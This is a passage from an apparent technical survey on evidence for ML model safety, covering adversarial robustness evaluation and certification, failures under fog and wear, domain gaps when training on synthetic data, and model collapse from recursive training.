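AutoAttack, the standard suite, runs four attacks in turn without manual tuning, including one that does not use gradients. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that such a suite can fairly test. The network's gradients must be generally non-zero, it must give the same output each time for the same input, and it must not run an optimisation while classifying. They also invite adaptive attacks, which an expert designs against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. One method replaces a layer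 that hinders the attack with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Another averages the gradients over many random runs, and a third computes adversarial examples on a different network and then uses them against the defended one.

RobustBench publishes both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has obtained since:

| Defence on CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
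|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Network with a neural differential equation | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Network that keeps only its strongest activations | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. It appeared to add 1.57 points to the leading model's score, but an attack that used a smooth approximation of the MeanSparse layers cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without them. The neural differential equation's score fell by seven points on adversarial examples computed on the simpler network from which it was built. In both cases the standard suite had overestimated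 the defence, which became clear only when someone examined how the defence worked.

These corrections are also the reason to be careful with the 76.63% for the randomised defence. Its developers evaluated it themselves. They used the right type of attack, averaging gradients over 20 random runs per step, but Huang and colleagues note that adaptive attacks frequently break defences that depend on randomness. The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the person who designs it, so it is awkward to require one in a standard. An assessor can at least ask that the person be independent of the developer and have full access to the model.

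Even a well-measured robustness score may not predict how a deployed system performs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a thesis on safety-critical applications, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world performance under attack. It also reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders who have to retrain.

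### Certificates

Certification proves that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on a given input, whereas testing with attacks can miss a stronger attack. For the linear classifier, dividing the margin of 1.5 by the weights' total of 3 gives 0.5, so no change of less than 0.5 per feature can flip the decision. Deep networks are much harder to certify. Brau and colleagues explain that an exact check of common types of network is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time required can become impractical as the network grows.

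Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a slightly different classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, has the original model classify each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote only slightly. If the leading class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, the answer is stable within a radius of

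$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two terms are 2.326 and $-2.326$, so $R = 0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16$.

This radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all colour values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers an equal change of about 5 levels out of 255 in every value, which is less than the usual limit of 8. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than one level in every value. A radius that seems large for a small image can therefore cover only very small changes per value in the larger images that a car or a scanner produces.

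The developer also has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, a developer who wants 99.9% confidence can claim only that $p_A$ is at least about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at this noise level. Getting the same answer for all of 100,000 copies raises the radius to about 1.9, but a vehicle that has to classify many images a second can't run its network 100,000 times for each one.

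Brau and colleagues' tutorial covers networks with a known Lipschitz constant, whose predictions can be certified with a single run of the network. The constant $L$ limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. For Euclidean distance, the certified radius, within which no change to the input can alter the prediction, is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. With $L = 1$ and a gap of 1, the radius is about 0.71. The developer has to build every layer so that its constant is known, then train for large gaps. According to Huang and colleagues, certified methods in general either slow the model down considerably or do worse against actual attacks than the best adversarially trained models.

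A proof gives a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. No adversarially trained network that scores 73% under attack has a comparable proven lower bound. However, the small network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, which makes it too inaccurate to deploy.

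Brau and colleagues also warn that a certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A model that confidently classifies a cyclist as a road sign can receive a large certified radius for that mistake. A safety case should therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified at the stated radius. This figure still doesn't cover conditions missing from the test set.

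### Fog, wear and stickers

Critics of this research object that almost nothing that goes wrong on a road looks like faint noise spread over an image. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole scene, worn paint removes part of a lane marking, and a sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. If a sticker covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range, the Euclidean distance is about 8.7, more than seven times the certified radius in the example above. Even small shifts and rotations of the image can cause errors in leading models, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes, although a driver would hardly notice them.

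Croce and colleagues, who developed the leaderboard, provide some of the evidence for the objection. They tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. This is probably because adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out. Those models date from 2019 and 2020, and newer ones trained on generated images may do better, but such a large loss of accuracy would be dangerous in a vehicle.

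In defence of adversarial training, Croce and colleagues point out that fog is one of the bad cases, and that the training helps on average over the full set of artificial corruptions, which also includes blur and noise. They also list studies in which robust models transferred better to new tasks or resisted types of change they had not been trained on. Mądry and colleagues treated the pixel limit as a starting point. Their min-max formula works with any set $\mathcal{S}$, so a developer who can describe rotations or stickers mathematically can train against them. Bartoldson and colleagues think the small problem is worth studying because it remains unsolved. If nobody can make a classifier of tiny photographs reliable under a precisely defined change, they see little reason to trust claims about changes that nobody can define.

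The last reply is a good argument for continuing the research, but it doesn't help a manufacturer who wants to use a robustness score as evidence of safety in bad weather. The average over corruptions doesn't help much either, because it can hide poor performance in a condition the car will drive in, such as fog. Small-perturbation robustness is relevant evidence where an attacker could tamper with the digital image itself, for instance between a scanner and the software that reads its output. To show that a model can handle weather and wear, the developer has to test it under those conditions, and has to repeat the tests after adversarial training even if the earlier version passed them.

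## When does a model trained on synthetic data fail on real data?

A model trained on synthetic data can fail on real inputs unlike anything the generator produced, and on inputs whose correct labels follow a different rule from the generator's. Testing on more synthetic data won't reveal either problem. In theory, the model can get almost every real input wrong. Measured performance gaps are usually much smaller, but they vary so much between test sets that a developer can't assume the gap will be small.

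*Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) divides the domain gap into an appearance gap (colour, material, texture and brightness) and a content gap (how often each label occurs and how scenes are laid out). A better renderer narrows the appearance gap but does not add a missing type of vehicle.

### If the synthetic data cover everything

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) analyses classifiers that choose between two labels. Real inputs $x$ follow a distribution $P_X$, and synthetic inputs follow $Q_X$. The analysis assumes that the label probabilities for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$, are the same in real and synthetic data. The real error $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ is the probability that a classifier $h$ mislabels a real example, and $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ is the same for synthetic examples. The best possible classifier, $y^*$,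 always picks the more probable label, so it errs only on ambiguous inputs.

Two further assumptions make synthetic training safe in principle:

- Any set of inputs with a positive probability in reality also has a positive probability in the synthetic data: $P_X \ll Q_X$.
- The density ratio, which is how many times more common an input is in reality than in the synthetic data, never exceeds some number $C$: $dP_X/dQ_X \le C$.

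It follows that $\mathrm{err}_P(h) \le C\,\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ for every classifier $h$. For example, if every kind of scene is at most five times as common in the real data as in the synthetic data, a classifier with 1% error on synthetic data has at most 5% error on real data.

More synthetic data then also reduces the real error, at the same rate as more real data would. For a classifier $\hat y_n$ trained on $n$ synthetic examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

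$$\mathrm{err}_P(\hat y_n) - \mathrm{err}_P(y^*) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F} + r_n(\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ measures how far the best model of the chosen type is from the true label probabilities, $r_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant that grows with $C$. If $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is negligible, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples. The bound shrinks more slowly if the ratio has no upper limit. If only its mean square is finite, halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples.

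Odunlami and colleagues illustrated the favourable case with real points in a ring and synthetic points filling a disk that contained the ring. Across 100 training runs, the networks trained on synthetic points caught up with those trained on real ones, but their results varied far more when the training set was small, because few synthetic points fell in the ring. The researchers therefore advise developers to use many more synthetic examples than they would real ones.

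### If they miss a part

Generators usually miss part of the real distribution. The real distribution then splits into a covered part $P_X^a$ and a missed part $P_X^s$, so that $P_X = P_X^a + P_X^s$, and the missed part lies in a region that has probability zero under the synthetic distribution. The error on real data splits into the same two parts.

Suppose that the synthetic data cover 95% of real cases, that the model gets 1% of those wrong, and that it gets an unknown share $e$ of the other 5% wrong:

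$$\mathrm{err}_P = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05\,e$$

The real error is 0.95% if the model handles every missed case correctly and 5.95% if it gets them all wrong. The error on the synthetic test is 1% either way, assuming the test contains the covered cases in their real proportions. In a vehicle, the missed 5% would probably include many of the unusual and dangerous scenes, so the harm could differ between these two outcomes by much more than a factor of six.

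The upper end of that range is not just a pessimistic guess. Odunlami and colleagues consider a classifier $\tilde y$ that gives the best answer throughout the covered region and the opposite answer throughout the missed one. If the type of model is flexible enough to match $\tilde y$ except on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, real and synthetic alike, then some setting of its weights gives a classifier $\hat y$ with

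$$\mathrm{err}_Q(\hat y) - \mathrm{err}_Q(y^*) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{err}_{P^s}(\hat y) \ge \max_h \mathrm{err}_{P^s}(h) - \varepsilon$$

This classifier is nearly optimal on synthetic data but nearly as bad as possible on the missed cases. Even unlimited synthetic test data would not reveal this failure, because $\tilde y$ and the best classifier differ only on inputs that the generator never produces. The worst-case performance declines as the model becomes more flexible.

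A model trained on synthetic data can fail on real data even when the Wasserstein distance between the two datasets is small. This common measure of similarity is the smallest average distance by which the synthetic points would have to move to become the real ones. For example, suppose the only input is a brightness value, and real values are odd multiples of 0.001 while synthetic values are even multiples. Moving each value by about 0.001 turns one set into the other, yet they have no value in common, so a classifier could be right on every synthetic value and wrong on every real one. Finer steps can make the distance arbitrarily small, and the classifier could still be wrong on every real value.

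Gaps of this kind are realistic, even though nobody would design such a rule. A GAN that turns 512 random numbers into an image with 150,528 colour values can reach only a thin surface within the space of possible images, and real photographs will almost never lie exactly on it. It is less clear whether diffusion models have such gaps, because they may give some probability to every image. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that developers can almost never verify full coverage in practice.

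### What a limit on steepness restores

The worst case requires a model whose answer flips between points that are almost identical. A Lipschitz condition, which also underlies some of the robustness certificates described earlier, rules this out by limiting how fast a function can change. The guarantee needs three assumptions:

- The model's score $f$, whose sign decides the label, changes by at most $L_f$ per unit of distance: $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L_f\|x-x'\|$.
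- The true log-odds of the label, $f^*(x) = \log\frac{p(1\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)}$, change by at most $L^*$ per unit of distance.
- No label is ever certain or impossible: $p(y\mid x) > \kappa$ for some $\kappa > 0$.

Around each synthetic input $x$ where the model agrees with the best classifier, draw a ball of radius

$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

Inside the ball neither $f$ nor $f^*$ can change sign, so the model still agrees with the best classifier. If $U$ is the region that all the balls cover together, then

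$$\mathrm{err}_P(\hat y) - \mathrm{err}_P(y^*) \le P_X(X \notin U)$$

For example, if the model's score is 2 with $L_f = 4$, and the true log-odds are 1.5 with $L^* = 5$, the radius is 0.3, the smaller of 2/4 and 1.5/5. If 98% of real inputs fall inside at least one ball, the model's error on real data is at most two percentage points above the lowest possible error, even if no synthetic input matches a real one.

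Under similar conditions, a small Wasserstein distance limits the extra error, so the distance becomes useful again. However, a developer doesn't know the true log-odds or how steep they are, and so can't compute the radius for a real product. Forcing the model to be smoother also makes it worse at fitting sharp distinctions. The result is more useful for explaining why synthetic training so often works than as a number in a safety case.

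### Big cats and bears

To see how much of this matters for modern generators, Odunlami and colleagues recreated eight ImageNet categories, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each of the 10,400 real photographs. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each generated one image per caption, and the more expensive HunyuanImage 3.0 generated 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200.

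A network trained to tell real images from synthetic ones was almost always right for all four generators, although many of the synthetic images look photorealistic to people. This suggests that real and synthetic images occupy mostly separate regions, as in the brightness example. It doesn't prove it, because proof would require a network that classifies every possible image correctly, and this one made a few mistakes.

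The researchers then built a worst-case classifier by training a network on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was 99.25% on real images and at most 0.5% on synthetic ones. The conflicting labels would have made this impossible if the real and synthetic images had overlapped. A developer who compared models only on synthetic images could have chosen this one.

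This did not happen with ordinary training. The researchers trained 90 networks from 14 families on synthetic images alone, without reversed labels. For each generator, networks with a lower error on synthetic images also tended to have a lower error on real ones. The relationship was close to linear, with $r^2$ (the share of the variation in one error explained by a linear fit to the other) as high as 0.92 for Qwen-Image.

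The contrast shows that synthetic test results alone can't guarantee performance on real data, but that ordinary networks usually do much better than the worst case. Even with an $r^2$ of 0.92, the real error could be three times the synthetic error, and a developer needs real data to find the slope of the line relating them. The synthetic images were generated from captions of real photographs, so the content of the two sets matched about as closely as possible. The experiment therefore mostly tested the appearance gap, and the correlation could easily break down for a generator that leaves out whole kinds of scene.

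A simpler experiment by the same researchers gives some support to that worry. They moved a disk of synthetic points away from the real points in two directions. Moving it along the line that separated the classes did limited damage to the typical network. Moving it across the line soon removed one class from the training data, and the error rose sharply towards the level of random guessing. At one intermediate distance, runs with the same data and type of network ranged from the best possible accuracy to no better than chance.

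### Gaps measured in scans and on village roads

In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained diagnostic models entirely on images from Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator, and tested them on real patients. They report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

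| Task and real test set | Trained on synthetic images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray dataset | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA dataset | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones on CT | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public dataset | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private cohort | 0.663 | 0.628 |

Peng and colleagues call the two kinds of model comparable, which slightly overstates the evidence from the public datasets. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the synthetic-trained model scored lower in all three comparisons with the same number of real training images. For kidney stones, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.600 to 0.823, which is too wide to show that the models are equally good. In the retinal comparison, the training sets did not match because the real-trained model was VisionFM, an existing eye-imaging model.

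The drop on the private retinal cohort is far larger than any difference between the two kinds of training. The model trained on real images dropped just as far, so the synthetic images were probably not the main cause. But a developer who had tested only on the public dataset would have expected 0.963 and got 0.663. The generator's own training data may also have included public benchmark images, a risk that Peng and colleagues acknowledge. This would make public test sets look easier than images from new patients.

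Small defects in the synthetic images also lowered performance. The raw chest images had digital watermarks and showed more of the body than a real X-ray does. Training on them without cropping reduced the score from 0.792 to 0.643 on the Chest X-Ray dataset, but only from 0.877 to 0.865 on the RSNA dataset. Models with similar AUROCs also differed in calibration. The synthetic-trained models gave better risk estimates than the real-trained ones for pneumonia and kidney stones, but tended to overestimate risk in other tasks.

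In other medical studies, the gap depended just as much on the test. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), classifiers trained on synthetic scans to detect blood clots in the lung did almost as well as real-trained ones on one dataset but clearly worse on another. *2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training* (2026) reports that models trained on one type of synthetic X-ray rivalled real-trained models at finding anatomical landmarks on the pelvis. The researchers kept the distribution of pelvis positions the same across their synthetic datasets, and pelvic anatomy varies far less than the contents of a street, so coverage was easier to achieve.

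In driving, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, added rendered village scenes to 4,200 real images and tested 13 detectors on 517 real ones. They measured mean average precision, which combines the detector's misses and false alarms across 14 types of object. Their results for the larger models were:

| Detector | Real images only | Plus 2,100 synthetic | Plus 4,200 synthetic |
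|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| YOLO26m | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| YOLOv5mu | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.691 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data improves detection, but with 2,100 synthetic images, only five of their 13 detectors improved, while seven got worse and one stayed the same. With 4,200, twelve got worse, and the average across all 13 fell by about three points. The differences are small and appear to come from single training runs, which weakens the evidence for both the gains and the losses. The test images also seem to come from the same 145 minutes of driving as the real training images, which favours the detectors trained on real images alone, so synthetic scenes might help more in a different county. Still, adding synthetic data can clearly make a detector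 worse, and the best ratio for one detector can be wrong for another.

### Different labels and inherited biases

All the guarantees above assume that identical inputs have identical label probabilities in synthetic and real data. Labelling conventions can break that assumption even when coverage is perfect. *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation* (2021) lists as an advantage that a simulator can label objects completely hidden from the camera, which a person labelling a real image cannot do. A detector trained on the simulator's labels may learn to report pedestrians behind parked vans where none is visible, and more synthetic data would reinforce this behaviour. A test with human labels would count those reports as false alarms.

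The village scenes contain a less obvious example. Zhu and colleagues had the renderer give each class of object its own colour, then used software to draw a box around each connected patch of colour. Even though every pixel label is correct, two scooters that touch in the image would get one box, whereas a person labelling the real images would draw two. In a crowded market, this difference could account for some of the loss that the researchers attribute to differences in texture and lighting.

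A generator also reproduces the biases of its source. If a hospital's records contain few patients from some group, a generator trained on them will produce few records for that group. The hospital can generate more, but they will be variations on the same few patients. Kulynych and colleagues cite evidence that generating data from the developer's own training set gives at best modest gains over much simpler methods, such as repeating the under-represented records. Training repeatedly on generated data makes the problem worse because rare cases disappear, an effect called model collapse.

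Errors in diagnosis carry over in the same way. If doctors at the source hospital missed a disease more often in women, the generator would learn to produce records of women with symptoms of the disease and a negative label. A test on other records from the same hospital would contain the same errors and score the model higher for reproducing them.

Synthetic data can correct an imbalance in a dataset if the generator adds information from outside it. Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana to add carotid ultrasound images for the youngest and oldest age groups in a cohort mostly aged 45 to 59. AUROC for identifying the younger group rose from 0.748 to 0.777, and for the older group from 0.790 to 0.814. These gains are modest, and the confidence intervals overlap. When the researchers replaced 240 real images with synthetic ones, the average score barely changed, so at this scale the synthetic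 images were about as useful as the real ones they replaced.

Adding synthetic images doesn't always improve a dataset's coverage of clinical findings. According to *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026), most generators aim for realism without controlling which findings appear, so they can add visual variety without adding new combinations of findings. For example, a thousand new X-rays showing only pneumonia may not teach a model to recognise pneumonia in a patient who also has a collapsed lung.

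### Variation, alignment and real data

Developers often try to narrow the gap between synthetic and real data by making synthetic images more realistic. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, cites several studies in which adding variation helped more than adding realism. This fits the theory, since variation can extend coverage to new inputs, while realism mostly improves inputs already covered. The researchers doubt that anyone can close the gap completely.

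Image translation restyles synthetic images, as Thales did with its GAN. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a miniature self-driving car whose developers trained a translator on 2,559 matched pairs of simulated and real images. When a driving model trained on real images drove in the simulator, translation cut its average distance from the ideal route from 28.0 to 13.1 cm. This is good evidence that the translated images resemble real ones to the model, but the test took place on the simulated track, so it doesn't show how much the translated images improve driving on the real one.

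Another form of domain adaptation, called adversarial alignment, makes the model's internal features similar for synthetic and real images. One network learns the task while a second learns to classify images as synthetic or real from the first network's features, and the first also learns to prevent this. Despite its name, the method involves no adversarial data. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite only limited gains for object detectors, probably because most of an image is background and the method mainly aligns that. Alignment can also cause errors when the labels are distributed differently in the two datasets. If pedestrians are common in the synthetic scenes and rare in the real ones, matching the two sets of features makes some real features of other objects resemble those of pedestrians. *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation* therefore brings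 the label frequencies closer together before aligning the features.

Some newer methods use a diffusion model to make each real input look more like the training data, without changing the trained model itself. In a car, the diffusion model would sit between the camera and the detector, where it might smooth a faint pedestrian out of the image.

Adding real data is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two synthetic versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Images from a diffusion model called EDM trained classifiers almost as well as the real photographs did, while images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 did much worse. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers trained on the poorer images, using 10% of the real ones. The F1 score combines precision (the share of a model's detections that are right) with recall, and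 1 is perfect. Averaging their results over the ten classes gives:

| Classifier | Synthetic only | After fine-tuning on 10% of real images | All real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Vision transformer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning closed about 70% of the gap for the small network and 80% for the transformer. Most of the gain over 150 passes through the data came in the first ten. Mixing was more effective but needed more real data. When real photographs made up 30% to 40% of the training set, Paxton and colleagues found no significant difference from using real photographs alone. They did not report results for training on those same real photographs without the synthetic ones. All the classifiers were already trained on ImageNet, so a few thousand real photographs might have been enough by themselves, and these results may overstate what the synthetic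 images contributed.

Researchers do not yet know why such small amounts of real data help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real images correct shortcuts, in which a model relies on an artefact of the generator instead of the object. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects, so a little real data could be enough to adjust them. Paxton and colleagues, however, found that classifiers trained on the poorer images differed from the first layers onwards. The amount of real data needed may therefore depend on how bad the synthetic data are, which is a reason to be wary of any fixed percentage.

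The order of training can also matter. *Optimizing 3D Diffusion Models for Medical Imaging via Multi-Scale Reward Learning* (2026) reports that training on synthetic scans and then fine-tuning on real ones worked better than training on real scans alone. In the lung-clot study, by contrast, mixing synthetic and real scans gave worse results than real scans alone on both datasets. Synthetic data seem to help most when there are too few real data to train a good model, and can dilute the real data when there are enough.

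The effect of adding real data also depends on which classes receive it. Frogs were the worst class in the poorer synthetic set, so Paxton and colleagues replaced only the frog images with real photographs. Recall for frogs rose by between 0.66 and 0.92, depending on the classifier, but precision fell by between 0.42 and 0.69, and average F1 over all classes fell slightly. The classifiers probably learned to label anything that looked like a real photograph as a frog, because the only real photographs in the training set were of frogs.

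If developers generate synthetic data only for a rare class, a detector could learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the target, and would then miss real targets. Thales' acoustic dataset carried this risk because nearly all the target images were synthetic, while the original clutter images were real. Generating clutter by the same method removes the shortcut, because a synthetic look then no longer predicts the label.

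## What is lost when models are trained on the output of other models?

A generator trained on real data leaves out some of what the data contained and adds errors. A second generator trained on that output keeps many of these faults and adds more. Repeating the process can lead to model collapse, in which rare cases disappear first and then most of the variety. Keeping the real data in the training set usually stops the average error from growing without limit, but rare cases can still vanish. A model can also acquire traits from the model that generated its training data, even if nobody could detect them by reading the data.

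### How the errors build up

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the first prominent demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They attribute it to finite samples, limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. With finite samples, a rare case may by chance be missing from the data that one model generates to train the next. A model with limited capacity can't represent the real distribution however much data it gets. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters will put many of its samples in the empty space between them. Imperfect optimisation means that training settles on a distorted solution even though the model could have represented a better one.

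Finite samples are enough to cause collapse without the other two. Suppose that each model is a normal distribution fitted to 100 values, and that it then generates 100 values for the next model. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Their own mean is the point that makes this average smallest, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 99/100:

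$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}\big] = \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\sigma^2_t\big], \qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original, but the median chain of models keeps only about 13%. The average is higher because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few chains end up with much more variance than the rest. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant, but the median chain still loses almost two-thirds of its variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1.

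### Why rare cases go first

In the original normal distribution, about one value in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean does not change, values that far out become about 4,000 times rarer, at one in 1.4 million. The share of values within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 90%. A developer looking at a few hundred samples would probably find nothing wrong with them.

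The same thing happens with categories. If a category has probability $q$, a sample of $M$ items contains none of it with probability $(1-q)^M$. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample gives the category a probability of zero, so it can never come back. Take a set of 10,000 street scenes, a few of which show a wheelchair user. Suppose that every model in the chain copies its training frequencies perfectly and generates 10,000 scenes for the next. The chance that no wheelchair users are left is then:

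| Scenes with a wheelchair user in the original 10,000 | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 0.2% | 3% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds the same pattern in a simple model of text, where the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

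The loss will barely change average accuracy. If the original set had five scenes with a wheelchair user, a model that got all five wrong would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. But if the safety case includes the claim that the vehicle detects wheelchair users, that claim is now false. A test set from the same generator would contain no wheelchair users either, and Odunlami and colleagues showed that synthetic tests can't reveal errors on inputs the generator never produces.

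Performance may suffer well before a category disappears. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore aims to forecast the probability that a generator's coverage of a rare region falls below a chosen fraction of its original level within a given number of generations. Such a forecast is more useful for a safety case than a proof that everything eventually collapses.

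### Ten generations of a small language model

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then had the model continue every 64-token block of that text to produce an artificial collection of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on the artificial collection and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real text cut it from 115 to 34.

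When language models were trained on earlier models' output and none of the original text, later generations predicted real text less well. Mixing in a random 10% of the original text at each generation kept the decline minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about cathedrals, though with muddled dates. By the ninth generation, the model continued the passage with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

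Later models produced more of the text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, which is the expected loss of variety. At the same time, they produced some passages that the first model would almost never have generated, because errors had accumulated. Generating text by searching for highly probable continuations, instead of sampling at random, probably sped up the loss of variety. Penalising repetition doubled the perplexity and did not prevent collapse.

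### Replacing the data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They compared replacement, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus the output of all its predecessors.

For linear regression, they could calculate the difference exactly. Each generation has $T$ examples with $d$ features, and the labels come from the previous model plus fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The test error of the $n$-th model is

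$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Under accumulation, the data from generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the training set when they are first added, so their noise adds to the squared error in proportion to $1/i^2$. By the tenth model, the squared error is ten times that of the first under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64 times, although the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

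A bounded error can still be unacceptable. If the first model only just met a safety requirement, a model with 64% more error would fail it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the related point that accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on the real data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories. Test loss rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Adding stories also makes the training set larger, but this did not explain the difference, because test loss still rose under replacement, though more slowly, when the synthetic sets grew at the same rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data were already synthetic and probably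 less varied than human writing.

Their test on photographs of faces is more worrying for safety. They used variational autoencoders, networks that compress images into short codes and learn to generate images from them. Under replacement, the generated faces eventually became nearly identical. Under accumulation, the error rose much more slowly and the faces kept major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories. Street scenes generated this way might also lose small details that matter for safety, such as a pedestrian's white cane.

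In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible result for a statistical model of language. Collapse is unavoidable when models train only on synthetic data, but it can be avoided if the mixture includes real data and the amount of synthetic data stays below a threshold.

### Small shares of wrong data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, are much more pessimistic, and report that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also start from linear regression, but with one generation of synthetic data, whose labels follow a different rule from the real ones. Let $p$ be the synthetic share of $n$ training examples, and $c^2$ the average squared difference between the labels that the two rules give. With many examples per feature, the test error is approximately

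$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error levels off. For example, with 100 features, noise of variance 1 and $c^2 = 1$ (very poor synthetic labels), a synthetic share of 10% gives an error of 0.02 for 10,000 examples and 0.0101 for a million. Without the synthetic data, the error would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001.

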